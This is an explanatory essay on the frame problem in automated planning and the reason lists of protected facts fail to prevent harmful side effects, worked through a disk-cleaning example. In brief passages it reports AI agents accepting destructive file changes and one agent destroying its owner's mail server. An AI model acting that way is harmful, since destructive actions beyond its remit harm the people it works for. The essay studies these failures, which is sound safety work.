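# Why listing forbidden changes for a planner runs back into the frame problem

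## What a planner is told, and what the frame problem was in 1969

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops programs to work out a course of action in advance. A planner takes a description of the current situation, a set of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The goal covers only a small part of the world, so the search doesn't penalize a sequence for breaking or deleting other things along the way.

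Designers have tried to prevent such damage by giving the planner a list of things it must not change. This list is hard to write, for reasons close to a difficulty that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and called the frame problem. Their problem was about description, because anyone who states in logic what an action does must also, it seems, state everything it does not do.

### The planning task

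Most work on planning uses a notation that goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, presented it as a planner for a robot that rearranges objects and finds its way between rooms. The laboratory had such a robot, called Shakey. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, describe STRIPS models as a long-standing standard in AI, and *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) uses the same definitions.

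A planning task in this form has four parts:

- **Facts.** A fact is a statement about the world that can be true in one state and false in another, such as "box 2 is at place b". (The technical literature also has "fluent", "atom" and "proposition".) The task has a finite set of them.
- **A starting state.** A state is simply a set of facts. Those in the set are true and all others count as false.
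- **A goal**, which is a set of facts that have to be true at the end.
- **Actions**, each with three lists. The preconditions are the facts that must be true before the action is possible, the add list holds the facts it makes true, and the delete list holds the facts it makes false.

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), write the rule for moving from one state to the next in a single line. If every precondition of action a is true in state s, the next state is

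(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a),

which means: take the facts in s, strike out those on the delete list, put in those on the add list. If a precondition is false, the action is unavailable. (Núñez-Molina and colleagues add first and delete afterwards, which makes a difference only for an action that has the same fact on both lists.) A plan is any sequence of actions, each available when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing all the goal facts.

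Planning researchers call this setting classical. Weld and Etzioni (1994) list its assumptions in *The First Law of Robotics*: the agent has complete and correct knowledge of the starting state, nothing changes unless the agent acts, and every action is indivisible and has entirely predictable effects. These assumptions are unrealistic, but they are useful here because they rule out ignorance and bad luck as explanations for any damage the planner does.

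### A plan by hand, and its side effects

Fikes and Nilsson illustrate their program with a robot and three boxes on a floor with four marked places, a to d. The robot starts at a, box 1 at b, box 2 at c and box 3 at d. The robot can go from place m to place n, written goto(m, n), or push box k from m to n, written push(k, m, n). To push a box, the robot must be at the same place as the box. If the only goal is for box 2 to be at b, two actions are enough.

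| Step | Precondition | Deletes | Adds | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | robot at a, box 1 at b, box 2 at c, box 3 at d |
| goto(a, c) | robot at a | robot at a | robot at c | robot at c, box 1 at b, box 2 at c, box 3 at d |
| push(box 2, c, b) | robot at c, box 2 at c | robot at c, box 2 at c | robot at b, box 2 at b | robot at b, box 1 at b, box 2 at b, box 3 at d |

The last state contains the goal fact, so the sequence is a plan. Four facts changed truth value between the first row and the last. Box 2 is now at b, which was the goal, and no longer at c. The robot is now at b and no longer at a.

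Klassen and colleagues define a side effect as any change the plan makes to the state that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. By that definition the plan has three side effects, and one of them, the absence of box 2 from c, is unavoidable if the box is to be somewhere else. The term is neutral. They give the example of a robot that finishes its work still holding a screwdriver, which may be convenient for the robot but a nuisance for everyone else who needs one.

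Many other sequences are plans for the same task. The robot could finish by going back to a, so that the only side effect is that box 2 is no longer at c. Or it could begin by going to d and needlessly pushing box 3 to a, then fetch box 2 as before. The definition of a plan does not distinguish between these sequences. A planner that prefers short plans will leave box 3 alone, but only because moving it takes two extra steps. When avoiding a side effect takes more steps than causing it, the same planner will choose the plan that causes it.

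STRIPS itself produced a plan of this untidy sort. In one of Fikes and Nilsson's test tasks the robot had to turn on a light switch too high on the wall for it to reach, and the goal was the single fact that the switch is on. The program's solution was to go to box 1, climb onto it, climb off again, push it to the switch, climb onto it and turn on the light. Fikes and Nilsson call the result interesting but non-optimal and put it down to the way their program searched. At the end box 1 has left its place and the robot is still standing on it, and both are perfectly in order as far as the goal is concerned. (The exercise was on paper only. The actual robot could neither climb boxes nor work switches.)

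Weld and Etzioni chose examples in which an agent carries out its order but causes harm. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves the steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup. A planner that checks only for the goal would report success in both cases.

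For a long time, classical planning researchers gave this little attention. Klassen and colleagues suggest this was because people usually build planning tasks by hand for one purpose and often leave out the symbols needed to represent a side effect. The box world above has sixteen facts, four possible places for each of four objects. A scratched floor is not among them, so the planner cannot represent a scratch even if the robot's wheels would make one.

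### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes came to planning from logic, two years before the STRIPS paper. They wanted a program that decides what to do by proving, in a formal language, that a certain strategy will achieve its goal. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) defines a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so the program works from partial information. In this logic, a fact that nobody has stated or proved is unknown, whereas a fact missing from a STRIPS state is false.

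McCarthy and Hayes use the example of a telephone call. One person, p, wants to talk to another, q, and plans to look up q's number in the telephone book and then dial it. McCarthy and Hayes write down seven premises that look sufficient to prove that the plan works. Under these premises, p has a telephone and a telephone book, q is at home and has an entry in the book, looking up an entry gives one the number, and dialling the number of someone who is at home leads to a conversation with them. But it does not follow that p ends up talking to q, because the premises place q at home and give p a telephone only in the situation before the look-up, and p dials in the situation after it.

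Common sense fills the gap, since we know that leafing through a book does not make telephones vanish or send people out of their houses. Deduction cannot fill it, because a conclusion follows from premises only if it holds in every world compatible with them, and all seven premises are compatible with a world in which the telephone disappears during the look-up. McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by adding to the premise about looking up numbers that q stays wherever q was and p keeps whatever p had. They called such additions "quite ad hoc" and noted that with n actions and m facts, one might have to write down mn such conditions.

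A smaller example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, makes the count easier to see. Two rules describe two actions: after someone paints an object a certain colour it has that colour, and after someone moves it to a certain position it is at that position. Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. From the rules one can prove that A is now in the garden, but not that it is blue, because nothing excludes the possibility that the move changed its colour. Two more sentences are needed:

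- An object that had a given colour before a move has the same colour after it.
- An object that was at a given position before someone painted it is at the same position afterwards.

These are frame axioms, each stating that a given action leaves a given fact unchanged. Two actions and two properties make four action-property pairs, of which two are effects and two need a frame axiom. Most actions leave most things unchanged, so the share of effects shrinks in larger domains, and the encyclopedia puts the number of frame axioms at almost MN for M actions and N properties.

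This growth appears even in the box world, which has 16 facts and 48 actions: 12 ways of going from one place to another and 36 ways of pushing one of three boxes. That makes 768 pairs of an action and a fact. Each journey changes two facts and each push changes four, for a total of 168 effects. In the other 600 pairs, the action leaves the fact unchanged, and somebody has to state that. If the designer adds one fact, such as that a vase in the corner is intact, there are 48 more pairs to settle, one for each action.

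General sentences with variables cut down the writing, because a single sentence can cover every box and every journey, but a program that uses them still has as much work to do. Cordell Green, a colleague of Fikes and Nilsson, had built a planner that worked entirely by proving theorems. In *STRIPS*, a technical note written before their own program was finished, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) pointed out that such a system may have to prove again, after each journey in the search, that a box has stayed where it was. According to the 1971 paper, Green's planner failed on the version of the three-box problem that STRIPS solved in four actions, though it had solved a simpler version that took two.

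### The STRIPS convention

McCarthy and Hayes had sketched a possible solution but did not develop it very far. They suggested attaching facts to a "frame" and describing each action by the facts it changes, presuming all the others unchanged. Raphael (1970), in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, described the difficulty as keeping an appropriate "frame of reference" at each stage of solving a problem, and wrote that he had no solution to present.

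Nilsson and Fikes adopted the presumption as a working rule that whatever an action does not list stays as it was. In the formula for the next state, every fact in s stays unless it is on the delete list, and a fact that was false stays false unless the add list contains it. For the box world, two general descriptions with six list entries between them replace all 600 frame axioms. When the robot walks to c, the planner copies the fact that box 3 is at d into the next state without proving that the box stayed there. It uses its theorem prover only for questions about a single state, such as whether the goal is true in it.

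The convention is only as reliable as the lists. If someone forgets to list an action's effect, the planner calculates as though the effect did not occur. Fikes and Nilsson ran into this with facts that depend on other facts. If box 1 is next to box 2 and the robot pushes box 1 away, "next to" becomes false, although the push action's lists mention only locations. To fix this, Fikes and Nilsson divided facts into primitive ones, which the lists must cover, and derived ones, which the planner drops when the primitive facts they depend on are deleted. Two decades later, in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called their own solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed" and credited Vladimir Lifschitz with a satisfactory account of what the notation means. Logicians have since formalised the assumption that things stay as they are unless an action changes them, and according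 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the technical problem is more or less solved. Philosophers meanwhile took the name "frame problem" for the broader question of how a reasoner finds what is relevant without examining everything.

Programs without such a rule can still run into the frame problem. *ProRAC* (2025) describes language models that, when asked to track an action's results, sometimes changed the state of unrelated objects.

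Because the lists account for every change, a STRIPS planner can compute exactly which facts a plan will alter before the robot moves, at least among the facts it has symbols for. These include the plan's side effects, but the planner does not use this information when it tests whether a sequence of actions is a plan.

### The qualification problem

McCarthy and Hayes noticed a second difficulty in the telephone example, this time with preconditions. Under their rules, if p looks up q's number, p will know it, and dialling it will lead to a conversation with q. They then listed ways this might fail. The page may be missing from the book, or p may be blind. Someone may have inked out the number, or the telephone company may have printed it wrongly. Perhaps q got a telephone only recently. The system may be out of order, or q may suddenly be incapacitated.

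One can add a condition to the rule for each of these seven difficulties and still think of others. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that excluding them one by one is impractical. They proposed instead to write that dialling *normally* leads to a conversation, and to let the program conclude that it probably will unless it has a statement to the contrary, such as that the telephone system is broken. They warned that the proposal was tentative and might prove useless. They were more confident that the underlying problem mattered, and described it as "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong".

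McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates the qualification problem with a rowboat. You can use one to cross a river only if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. You can keep adding requirements until the rule for using a rowboat is almost impossible to apply, and anyone will still be able to think of another.

There are many frame axioms, but a patient designer can write them all because they cover only actions and facts already in the description. Qualifications have no such limit, since a designer must think of a possibility such as the torn page, and add it to the vocabulary, before writing the condition that excludes it.

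McCarthy makes the point with the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat for two, without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. He imagines giving it to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. The puzzle does not mention a bridge, but it does not exclude one either. If bridges are excluded, the man proposes a helicopter, and if helicopters are excluded too, he proposes a winged horse. When he hears the intended answer, he objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy thinks it would be cheating to add a clause saying that there is no other way across and that nothing can go wrong with the boat, since people solve the puzzle without one.

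## The dilemma: a short list permits most harms, a full list permits no plan

Weld and Etzioni described the case of the disk-cleaning program in two sentences and gave no file sizes. Adding some invented figures turns it into a planning task small enough to check every reachable state by hand.

### The task

A disk holds 100 units of data, and 95 are in use. A program must bring usage under 90, so it has to free more than five units. It cannot touch 55 of the units in use. The other 40 belong to three files.

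| File | Size | On tape | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| thesis.tex | 10 | no | its author |
| old.tar | 10 | yes | nobody |
| server.log | 20 | yes | a colleague's program, which is writing to it |

The program can delete a file, compress it to half its size, or copy it to tape. It describes the disk with ten facts: exists(f), compressed(f) and taped(f) for each of the three files f, and low, which is true whenever usage is under 90. At the start all three files exist, old.tar and server.log are on tape, and every other fact is false. The only goal is low.

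No action sets low directly. The planner works out after every step whether low is true, based on what remains on the disk. To keep the example small, the planner has no action for restoring or decompressing a file.

The goal holds in 48 of the 54 states the program can reach. Deleting any one of the files is enough, and so is compressing server.log. Compressing only thesis.tex or only old.tar brings usage to exactly 90, which is still too high, but compressing both is enough. The program can leave thesis.tex whole, compressed or deleted, in each case with or without a tape copy, which makes six conditions. The other two files are already on tape, so they have three conditions each, giving 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 states. The goal fails only in the six states where server.log is whole, thesis.tex and old.tar are both still on disk, and at most one of those two is compressed.

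### A single rule about tape copies

Weld and Etzioni gave their program a rule never to delete a file that has no tape copy. They called such a rule a dont-disturb constraint and let it override the goal. The program would therefore have to copy thesis.tex to tape before deleting it, or find the space elsewhere.

The planner can free the space by deleting server.log. That file is on tape, so the rule does not protect it, and deleting it brings usage down to 75. Deleting old.tar, which brings usage down to 85, satisfies the rule and the goal equally well. If the designer has added a mild preference for free space, deleting server.log ranks higher. But that removes a file the colleague's program was writing to, and the tape copy will lack the latest entries.

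The rule excludes nine of the 48 successful states, those in which thesis.tex is gone and has no copy. Of the remaining 39, server.log is deleted in 15 and compressed in another 15. So in more than three quarters of the outcomes that satisfy both the goal and the rule, the program has interfered with the one file somebody was using.

A better rule in the same vocabulary would not help much, because the ten facts describe old.tar and server.log in the same way. Both exist, both are on tape and neither is compressed. Any general rule in these terms that lets the program delete one also lets it delete the other. The designer can add a rule that mentions server.log by name, which works until the colleague starts a second program with its own log. Or the designer can introduce a new fact, inuse(f), and forbid deleting any file for which it is true, but then somebody has to keep that fact up to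 date. The program may also still compress server.log, which could break the colleague's program while it has the file open, so the list needs a rule about compression too.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same sort of patching with a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. The designer can penalize breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify every such disruption. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) attributes the gaps to users, who often lack the time, patience or foresight to go through everything that may or may not change, and may wrongly assume that the machine has common sense about cats and vases.

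A list of forbidden commands also has gaps because a command's name may not reveal its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system that keeps an AI agent's changes provisional until the user accepts them. The tests included eleven tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as deleting source files or overwriting a configuration. No agent reliably prevented the damage without the new file system. The file system made the changes visible, and agents sometimes undid them unprompted. In one case, an agent read two altered files and accepted the changes as "expected validation fixes". It had an accurate record of the changes but misjudged whether the user would want them.

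Getting a planner to obey a rule is easier than writing the rule. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied how planners can keep a formula false throughout a plan, once somebody has supplied the formula. For the tape rule, it would be "some file is neither on the disk nor on tape". Their planners learn during the search which states inevitably lead to a violation, and this often worked better than only discarding states where the formula is true.

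### Protecting every fact

A designer who is tired of finding gaps might protect all ten facts at once, by forbidding the program to make any true fact false or any false fact true. This is a blanket ban, and no plan for any unfinished task can satisfy it. The proof is short:

1. Let s₀ be the starting state and s₁, …, sₙ the states after each of a plan's n actions. The ban requires every fact to have the same truth value in each of these states as in s₀.
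2. A state is the set of facts that are true in it. Two states that agree on every fact are therefore the same state, so s₁ = s₀, s₂ = s₀, and so on up to sₙ = s₀.
3. Since the sequence is a plan, all the goal facts are true in sₙ. But sₙ is s₀, so they were true at the start.

Conversely, if the goal facts are true at the start, a plan with no actions reaches the goal and satisfies the ban. So a task is solvable under a blanket ban if and only if its goal already holds.

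In the disk example, low is false at the start, so there is no plan. The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to disks, and a larger set of actions or a more powerful search would make no difference. Letting facts change during the plan wouldn't help either if they must all return to their original values by the end, because that still requires sₙ = s₀, which is all step 3 uses.

A program forbidden to change anything can still comply by doing nothing. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe a robot told to turn off a switch in the far corner of a building. If it may not dirty the carpet, move a box or open a door, it can stay where it is, which is safe but useless. They therefore define a safe policy (a rule for choosing actions) as one that changes nothing without permission and also reaches the goal. No such policy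 exists for their robot at the outset.

Even an agent that does nothing obeys a ban on all changes only under classical planning's assumption that nothing changes unless the agent acts. Zhang and colleagues (2018) mention the current time as a feature that a description of the world might include. If the planner's facts include the time and the designer protects every fact, the agent breaks the ban by waiting.

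### Exempting the goal, then the means

A designer who protects every fact doesn't intend to forbid the goal, so they can take `low` off the protected list and leave the other nine facts on it. Every state in the plan may then differ from the starting state only in `low`. Any two successive states can therefore differ only in `low` as well, so a plan is allowed only if each of its actions changes nothing but goal facts.

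No action on the disk does this. Any deletion, compression or copy that has an effect changes an exists, compressed or taped fact, and low becomes true only as a result. Usage stays at 95 unless one of those nine facts changes.

A full list does permit some tasks. In the 2018 version of the building, operating the switch changes only the switch, so a robot already beside it could turn it off. If the robot first had to take a step, its location would change and the ban would rule out the plan. Zhang and colleagues treat location as free to change, on the grounds that the user's goal implies this.

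This exempts the means as well as the goal, which is hard to object to when the means is a robot's location. It is less clear which means to exempt on the disk. Suppose the tape rule stays in force and the designer looks for minimal exemptions, meaning sets of facts that make a plan possible if all of them may change, but not if the designer protects any one of them again. There are five such sets, and each belongs to a different plan.

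| Plan | Usage afterwards | Facts that must be free to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete old.tar | 85 | low, exists(old.tar) | nobody notices |
| delete server.log | 75 | low, exists(server.log) | the colleague's program loses its log |
| compress server.log | 85 | low, compressed(server.log) | the colleague's program may fail |
| copy thesis.tex to tape, then delete it | 85 | low, taped(thesis.tex), exists(thesis.tex) | the author has to fetch the thesis from tape |
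| compress thesis.tex and old.tar | 85 | low, compressed(thesis.tex), compressed(old.tar) | the author has to decompress the thesis |

The designer can't avoid choosing among these sets by exempting only what every plan has to change, or by exempting everything that appears in any set. The five sets share only one fact, low, and there is no plan if low alone is exempt. Exempting everything in any of the sets frees eight of the ten facts. The remaining two are that old.tar is on tape and that server.log is on tape, and no action can change either one anyway. The tape rule would then be the only protection left, and the program could delete server.log again.

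Counting changes does not solve the problem either. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) has planners keep down the number of facts that differ between the starting and final states. By that measure, the first three plans in the table tie at two. Without the tape rule, deleting thesis.tex outright would tie with them, since it would also change only two facts.

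The difference between deleting old.tar and deleting server.log is that somebody needs the log. Preferring the first plan requires a judgement about what matters, and the ten facts do not contain the information for it. The designer protected everything to avoid making such judgements one at a time, but now has to make one to get any plan.

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result with their robot. They sort the features of the building into those the robot may change, those it must not change and those the user has not mentioned, and to be safe they forbid changes to the unmentioned features as well. In the 2020 version, every route to the switch then breaks a prohibition. One crosses the carpet and dirties it. Two others avoid the carpet but require the robot to open a door and move one of two boxes. The robot could reach the switch if the user let it either dirty the carpet or open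 the door and move the first box. In the 2018 paper, the boxes may hold fragile things, and only the user knows what is in them.

Mathematicians face a related problem in linear programming, the search for the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints. If the constraints contradict one another, one approach is to drop as few as possible. Zhang and colleagues borrow tools from this work, but their robot can't drop constraints on its own. It has to ask the human, and may lift a prohibition only after the human agrees.

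Asking about everything would, in their words, be "unbearably tedious", so the 2018 algorithm first works out which features are worth asking about. It leaves out a third box and a third door because the robot's best route would never change them, whatever the user allowed. The order of the questions also affects how many are needed. In a small example from the 2020 paper, there are two routes to the switch. Both disturb object 1, and one also disturbs object 2 while the other also disturbs object 3. The chance that the human will allow the disturbance is 0.5 for object 1 and 0.6 for each of the others. If the robot asks about object 1 first, it needs 1.7 questions on average to find a permitted route or establish that there is none, because a no rules out both routes. If it starts with one of the other objects, where a yes is more likely, it needs 2.24. Planning can therefore reduce the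 number of judgements that people have to make, but people still have to supply the answers. If the human refuses both the carpet and the door, the robot has to report that it cannot reach the switch safely.

A designer who wants to choose the exemptions in advance, without asking questions, also has to know which facts can be protected while still allowing a plan. On the disk there are nine facts besides the goal, so there are 2⁹ = 512 ways to protect some and exempt the rest, and one could test each. Every additional fact doubles that number, and each test is a separate planning problem. Pozanco and colleagues say that in larger tasks it is impossible to determine in advance which facts can keep their values without making the task unsolvable.

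### Frame axioms and prohibitions

Amodei and colleagues remark in a footnote that the difficulty of identifying every disruption seems intuitively related to the frame problem, but they do not develop the idea. The disk example allows a more exact comparison.

The program has nine actions and ten facts, which make 90 pairs when counted as in the box world. Deleting a file can change three facts, compressing it can change two, and copying it to tape can change one. Across three files that makes 18 effects, so the other 72 pairs need frame axioms.

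Prohibitions multiply in a similar way. If they restrict particular actions, there is again one question for each pair of an action and a fact, such as whether compressing may affect a file in use. If they restrict results, there is one question for each pair of a task and a fact, because the same fact may need protection in one task and not in another. The program may delete old.tar when cleaning the disk, but not when the task is to send an auditor the file's contents. It may delete server.log if the task is to retire the colleague's server for good. With T tasks and N facts, there are up to TN questions about what may change. The answer to most of them is presumably no, just as most actions leave most facts unchanged.

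Amodei and colleagues give a reason to think the work is smaller than the product suggests. Knocking over furniture is probably bad in many tasks, so a designer could protect furniture once and make exceptions for the tasks that require moving it. This would save writing much as the STRIPS convention does, though that convention covers what actions leave unchanged and doesn't settle what they are allowed to change.

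The product may also be too small, because permissions can depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who does not mind open interior doors as long as the exterior doors stay closed. The tape rule has the same form, since whether the planner may remove thesis.tex depends on whether a copy exists. A complete list would then have to cover combinations of truth values, and ten facts have 1,024 combinations.

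Prohibitions, like frame axioms, have an open-ended set of exceptions. Moving an object does not usually change its colour, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it does if the object is moved into a pot of paint. It is wrong to delete a file that has no tape copy, unless the file is a virus, a crashed program left it behind, or its author has asked for its removal. It is wrong to touch a log that a program is writing to, unless the program has malfunctioned and the log is about to fill the disk. Somebody has to think of each exception before it can be listed, as with the torn page in McCarthy and Hayes's telephone book.

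Even the number N depends on a choice of vocabulary. The encyclopedia recounts an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on. Switching the refrigerator off then changes an astronomical number of facts about particles. Fodor was attacking the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged, which holds only for a suitable choice of facts. His argument also applies to a ban on change. The rule "protect every fact" gives no reason to leave out facts about fridgeons, which nobody wants to protect, or to add facts about the colleague's program, which the ten facts about the disk do not mention.

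The comparison is about the lists, and a planner can avoid the frame problem entirely and still cause harm. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect the secret of someone who was not its owner. The paper likens this to the frame problem because the agent failed to infer that its owner would lose the use of the server too. The disk-cleaning program, by contrast, correctly computes that server.log will be gone, and deletes it because neither the goal nor the tape rule counts against doing so.

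### Where a full list is possible

In a small world with a fixed set of facts, a designer can escape the dilemma by going through every fact. McCarthy conceded the same about frame axioms in *The Frame Problem Today* (1986), a short workshop abstract. He said that one can write out all the axioms when there are only a few actions and properties, but that this is unreasonable, and even infeasible, for a general-purpose database of common-sense knowledge, which has many of both. He added that human performance shows such lists to be unnecessary, since people are not conscious of large numbers of frame facts and do not recite them when telling someone what an action does.

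The disk is small enough that a designer who knows what the three files are for can exempt low and exists(old.tar) and protect the other eight facts. Deleting old.tar is then the only way to reach the goal, and it harms nobody. So the dilemma does not hold for every planning task. A blanket ban provably leaves no plan unless the goal already holds, but whether a short list permits most harms depends on how many harmful changes are possible in that world and how many of them the designer has thought of. If somebody can survey the world completely, the designer may have thought of them all.

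To write the complete list for the disk, the designer has to do most of the planner's work. Once the designer has decided that only old.tar may be deleted, the search has only one action left to find. The same list would also be wrong for the next task if that task needed old.tar.

According to the encyclopedia, philosophers objected to relevance rules in classical AI because the successes came from narrow domains such as chess, or from microworlds in which the set of potentially relevant facts is fixed and known in advance. An ordinary disk is not a microworld, and with 100,000 files and three facts for each, nobody will decide fact by fact what the cleaning program may change. The designer will instead write a rule for a whole class of files, perhaps that the program may delete anything that is on tape and that nobody has opened for a year. That rule covers thousands of files, possibly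 including one that a colleague's program reads every second January.

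## Filters for relevance, 1983 to 1990

A designer can have the planner check each plan only for the kinds of damage it is likely to do, rather than protect every fact. In the 1980s, Robert Wilensky's research group at Berkeley built a planner that worked this way, as part of a program that gave advice about the UNIX operating system. Philosophers were arguing at the time that no fixed filter could pick out the consequences that matter, since almost anything may turn out to matter. AI researchers answered that familiar techniques could keep a program from considering too much. Most of that debate was about efficient reasoning, which does not by itself prevent a planner from doing damage such as deleting the wrong file.

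### Goals that appear during planning

Wilensky (1981), in *A Model for Planning in Everyday Situations*, observed that most planners receive their goals from outside. He wanted a planner that could also infer goals, including from the consequences of its own plans. In his design, one component simulates a proposed plan in a hypothetical model of the world, and another, the goal detector, checks the result against the planner's likes and dislikes. If the simulation contains something the planner dislikes, avoiding it becomes a new goal, which may conflict with the original one.

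In Wilensky's main example, John wants to fetch his newspaper from outside while it is raining. The usual plan is to walk out and pick it up, but he would get wet, so staying dry becomes a second goal. The planner first tries the most specific remedy, a raincoat. If John cannot find his raincoat, he can send the dog, or forget the newspaper and listen to the radio. If nothing resolves the conflict, the planner compares the value of having the newspaper with that of staying dry. It can also settle for partial success, in which John runs and gets less wet.

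This planner changes its plan because of a side effect, which STRIPS could not do. But someone has to mark the side effect as unwelcome. The goal detector relies on the Noticer, which reports an event only if another part of the program has set it to look for that event. Wilensky accepts the plan of sending the dog because John "presumably doesn't care if Fido gets wet". For an owner who does care, the planner would need a different set of dislikes. Wilensky also assumes that all values can go on a single scale, and acknowledges that he has not resolved how to assign them.

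### How KIP uses a concern

*The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project* (Wilensky, Chin and colleagues, 1988) describes the UNIX Consultant, a program that answered beginners' questions in ordinary English. It told users what to type but could not run commands itself. Marc Luria wrote KIP, the Knowledge Intensive Planner, which was the component that worked out the commands.

Luria (1987), in *Expressing Concern*, criticised STRIPS and other early planners for checking every condition and every potential conflict. That would take too long for UNIX commands, and KIP often lacked the information to do so. Printing a file requires a working printer, electricity and an account on the machine, but someone who asks how to print a file doesn't mention any of these. Human consultants consider only a few possible problems, and Luria wanted KIP to do the same.

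KIP therefore examined only concerns, Luria's term for stored records of the ways a plan is likely to go wrong. Some concerns are about preconditions, such as having permission to read another person's file. Others are about side effects that conflict with something the user wants, and for these Luria distinguished goals from interests. A goal is a concrete state, such as preserving the contents of file1. An interest is more general, such as preserving the contents of one's files. KIP assumed that users had certain interests even if they didn't state them, and turned an interest into a goal only when a plan threatened it.

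In one of Luria's examples, a user asks how to move the file paul to the file mary. In UNIX this gives paul the name mary, and if there is already a file called mary, the command replaces it. By Luria's general account of the procedure, KIP goes through four steps:

1. It looks up a stored plan for the user's goal and finds the command `mv paul mary`.
2. It retrieves the concerns stored for that command. A concern about a side effect is connected both to the effect (an existing file disappears) and to the interest it threatens (preserving the contents of one's files).
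3. It determines whether this interest gives the user a specific goal in the present case, namely to keep the old file mary. If so, it creates a concern about this plan and this goal.
4. It looks at the degree of concern, a number from one to ten. If the degree is low, KIP drops the concern. If it is high, KIP tries to repair the plan or find another. In between, KIP may set the concern aside while it completes the plan, and then pass it on to the user as a warning.

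The user is told to type the command, with a warning that if the file mary exists, it will be deleted.

To set the degree of a concern about a side effect, the designer has to estimate how likely the effect is and how likely the user is to have the threatened goal, and judge how important that goal is. KIP can recommend a plan despite a high degree of concern if it finds nothing better. It then adds a warning and leaves the user to decide whether the side effect matters.

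Wilensky and colleagues give an example close to the disk-cleaning task. When a user asks how to free up disk space, the Consultant recommends the deletion command, `rm`, and warns that nobody can recover a removed file. When a user asks how to delete a file, it recommends the same command without the warning, because the user asked for the file to be removed. Exempting the goal in this way is enough for KIP, though not for a blanket ban, because KIP checks only a few recorded conflicts and allows every other change.

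Luria limited the number of records in two ways. UNIX commands formed a hierarchy in which each command inherited the concerns of the classes above it. KIP also assumed a normal situation, such as users working on their own files, and retrieved further concerns only when a question departed from it. If a user asked how to edit an ordinary file, KIP gave the command. If the file belonged to Jim, the user probably lacked permission to change it, so KIP suggested editing a copy. If the file belonged to the user's group, KIP gave the usual command and warned that it might not work.

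### Who wrote the concerns

Luria entered the concerns himself, based on his experience with UNIX and conversations with other users in his research group. He suggested that a later version might learn them by recording how often plans failed. Such a record could show how often `mv` replaces an existing file. But somebody would still have to classify the replacement as a failure, because the command did what its programmers intended.

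If nobody has written a concern, KIP treats the plan as safe. Wilensky and colleagues include a trace of KIP planning how to print a file on a particular printer. KIP finds no concerns about conditions or goal conflicts, so it fills in the details of the plan and returns it. The trace would look the same whether the designer had judged the command harmless or had never thought about it.

Wilensky and colleagues call the Consultant's knowledge of concerns "fragmentary" and say that similar questions may produce a warning in one case and none in another. In their sample session, for example, a user asks how to move a file to the file named blah, and the Consultant recommends `mv` without mentioning that an existing blah would be lost. Luria had used that danger to illustrate concerns the year before. Another user asks how to copy the file foo to the file blah and gets no warning either, though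 the copy command also overwrites an existing file.

Even a complete set of such warnings would not have solved the disk-cleaning problem. The warning about `rm` applies to every file, so it gives no reason to delete old.tar rather than server.log. KIP could leave that choice to the user because it never ran a command itself. A planner that carries out its own plans has to make the choice itself or ask the user.

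### Dennett's three robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, explains the relevance problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along with the battery. R1 resembles a planner that checks only whether a plan reaches the goal, not what else the plan changes. A protected list would not help such a planner, because it would not compare the plan's effects with the list.

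The designers build a second robot, R1D1, to deduce the side effects of its actions as well. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and the bomb explodes as it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. A planner that works the same way checks every fact for every plan it considers, which is how one would enforce a blanket ban. This is quick with ten facts about a disk. In a larger world, the time spent checking becomes a problem, in addition to the logical problem that a blanket ban rules out every plan.

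A third robot, R2D1, has a method for marking consequences as relevant or irrelevant. Its designers find it sitting outside the room and shout at it to do something. It replies that it is busy listing thousands of consequences it has found to be irrelevant so that it can ignore them, and then the bomb goes off. A planner works like R2D1 if it protects everything at first and permits each change only after establishing that it is harmless. Since most changes are harmless, the list of exemptions would be far longer than a list of harms.

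Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that a logical system given statements about relevance still draws unwanted conclusions, along with further conclusions about their irrelevance. Dennett argues that a program has to ignore most of its knowledge without examining it first. KIP does this because it reads the concerns attached to a command and never checks the colour of the walls.

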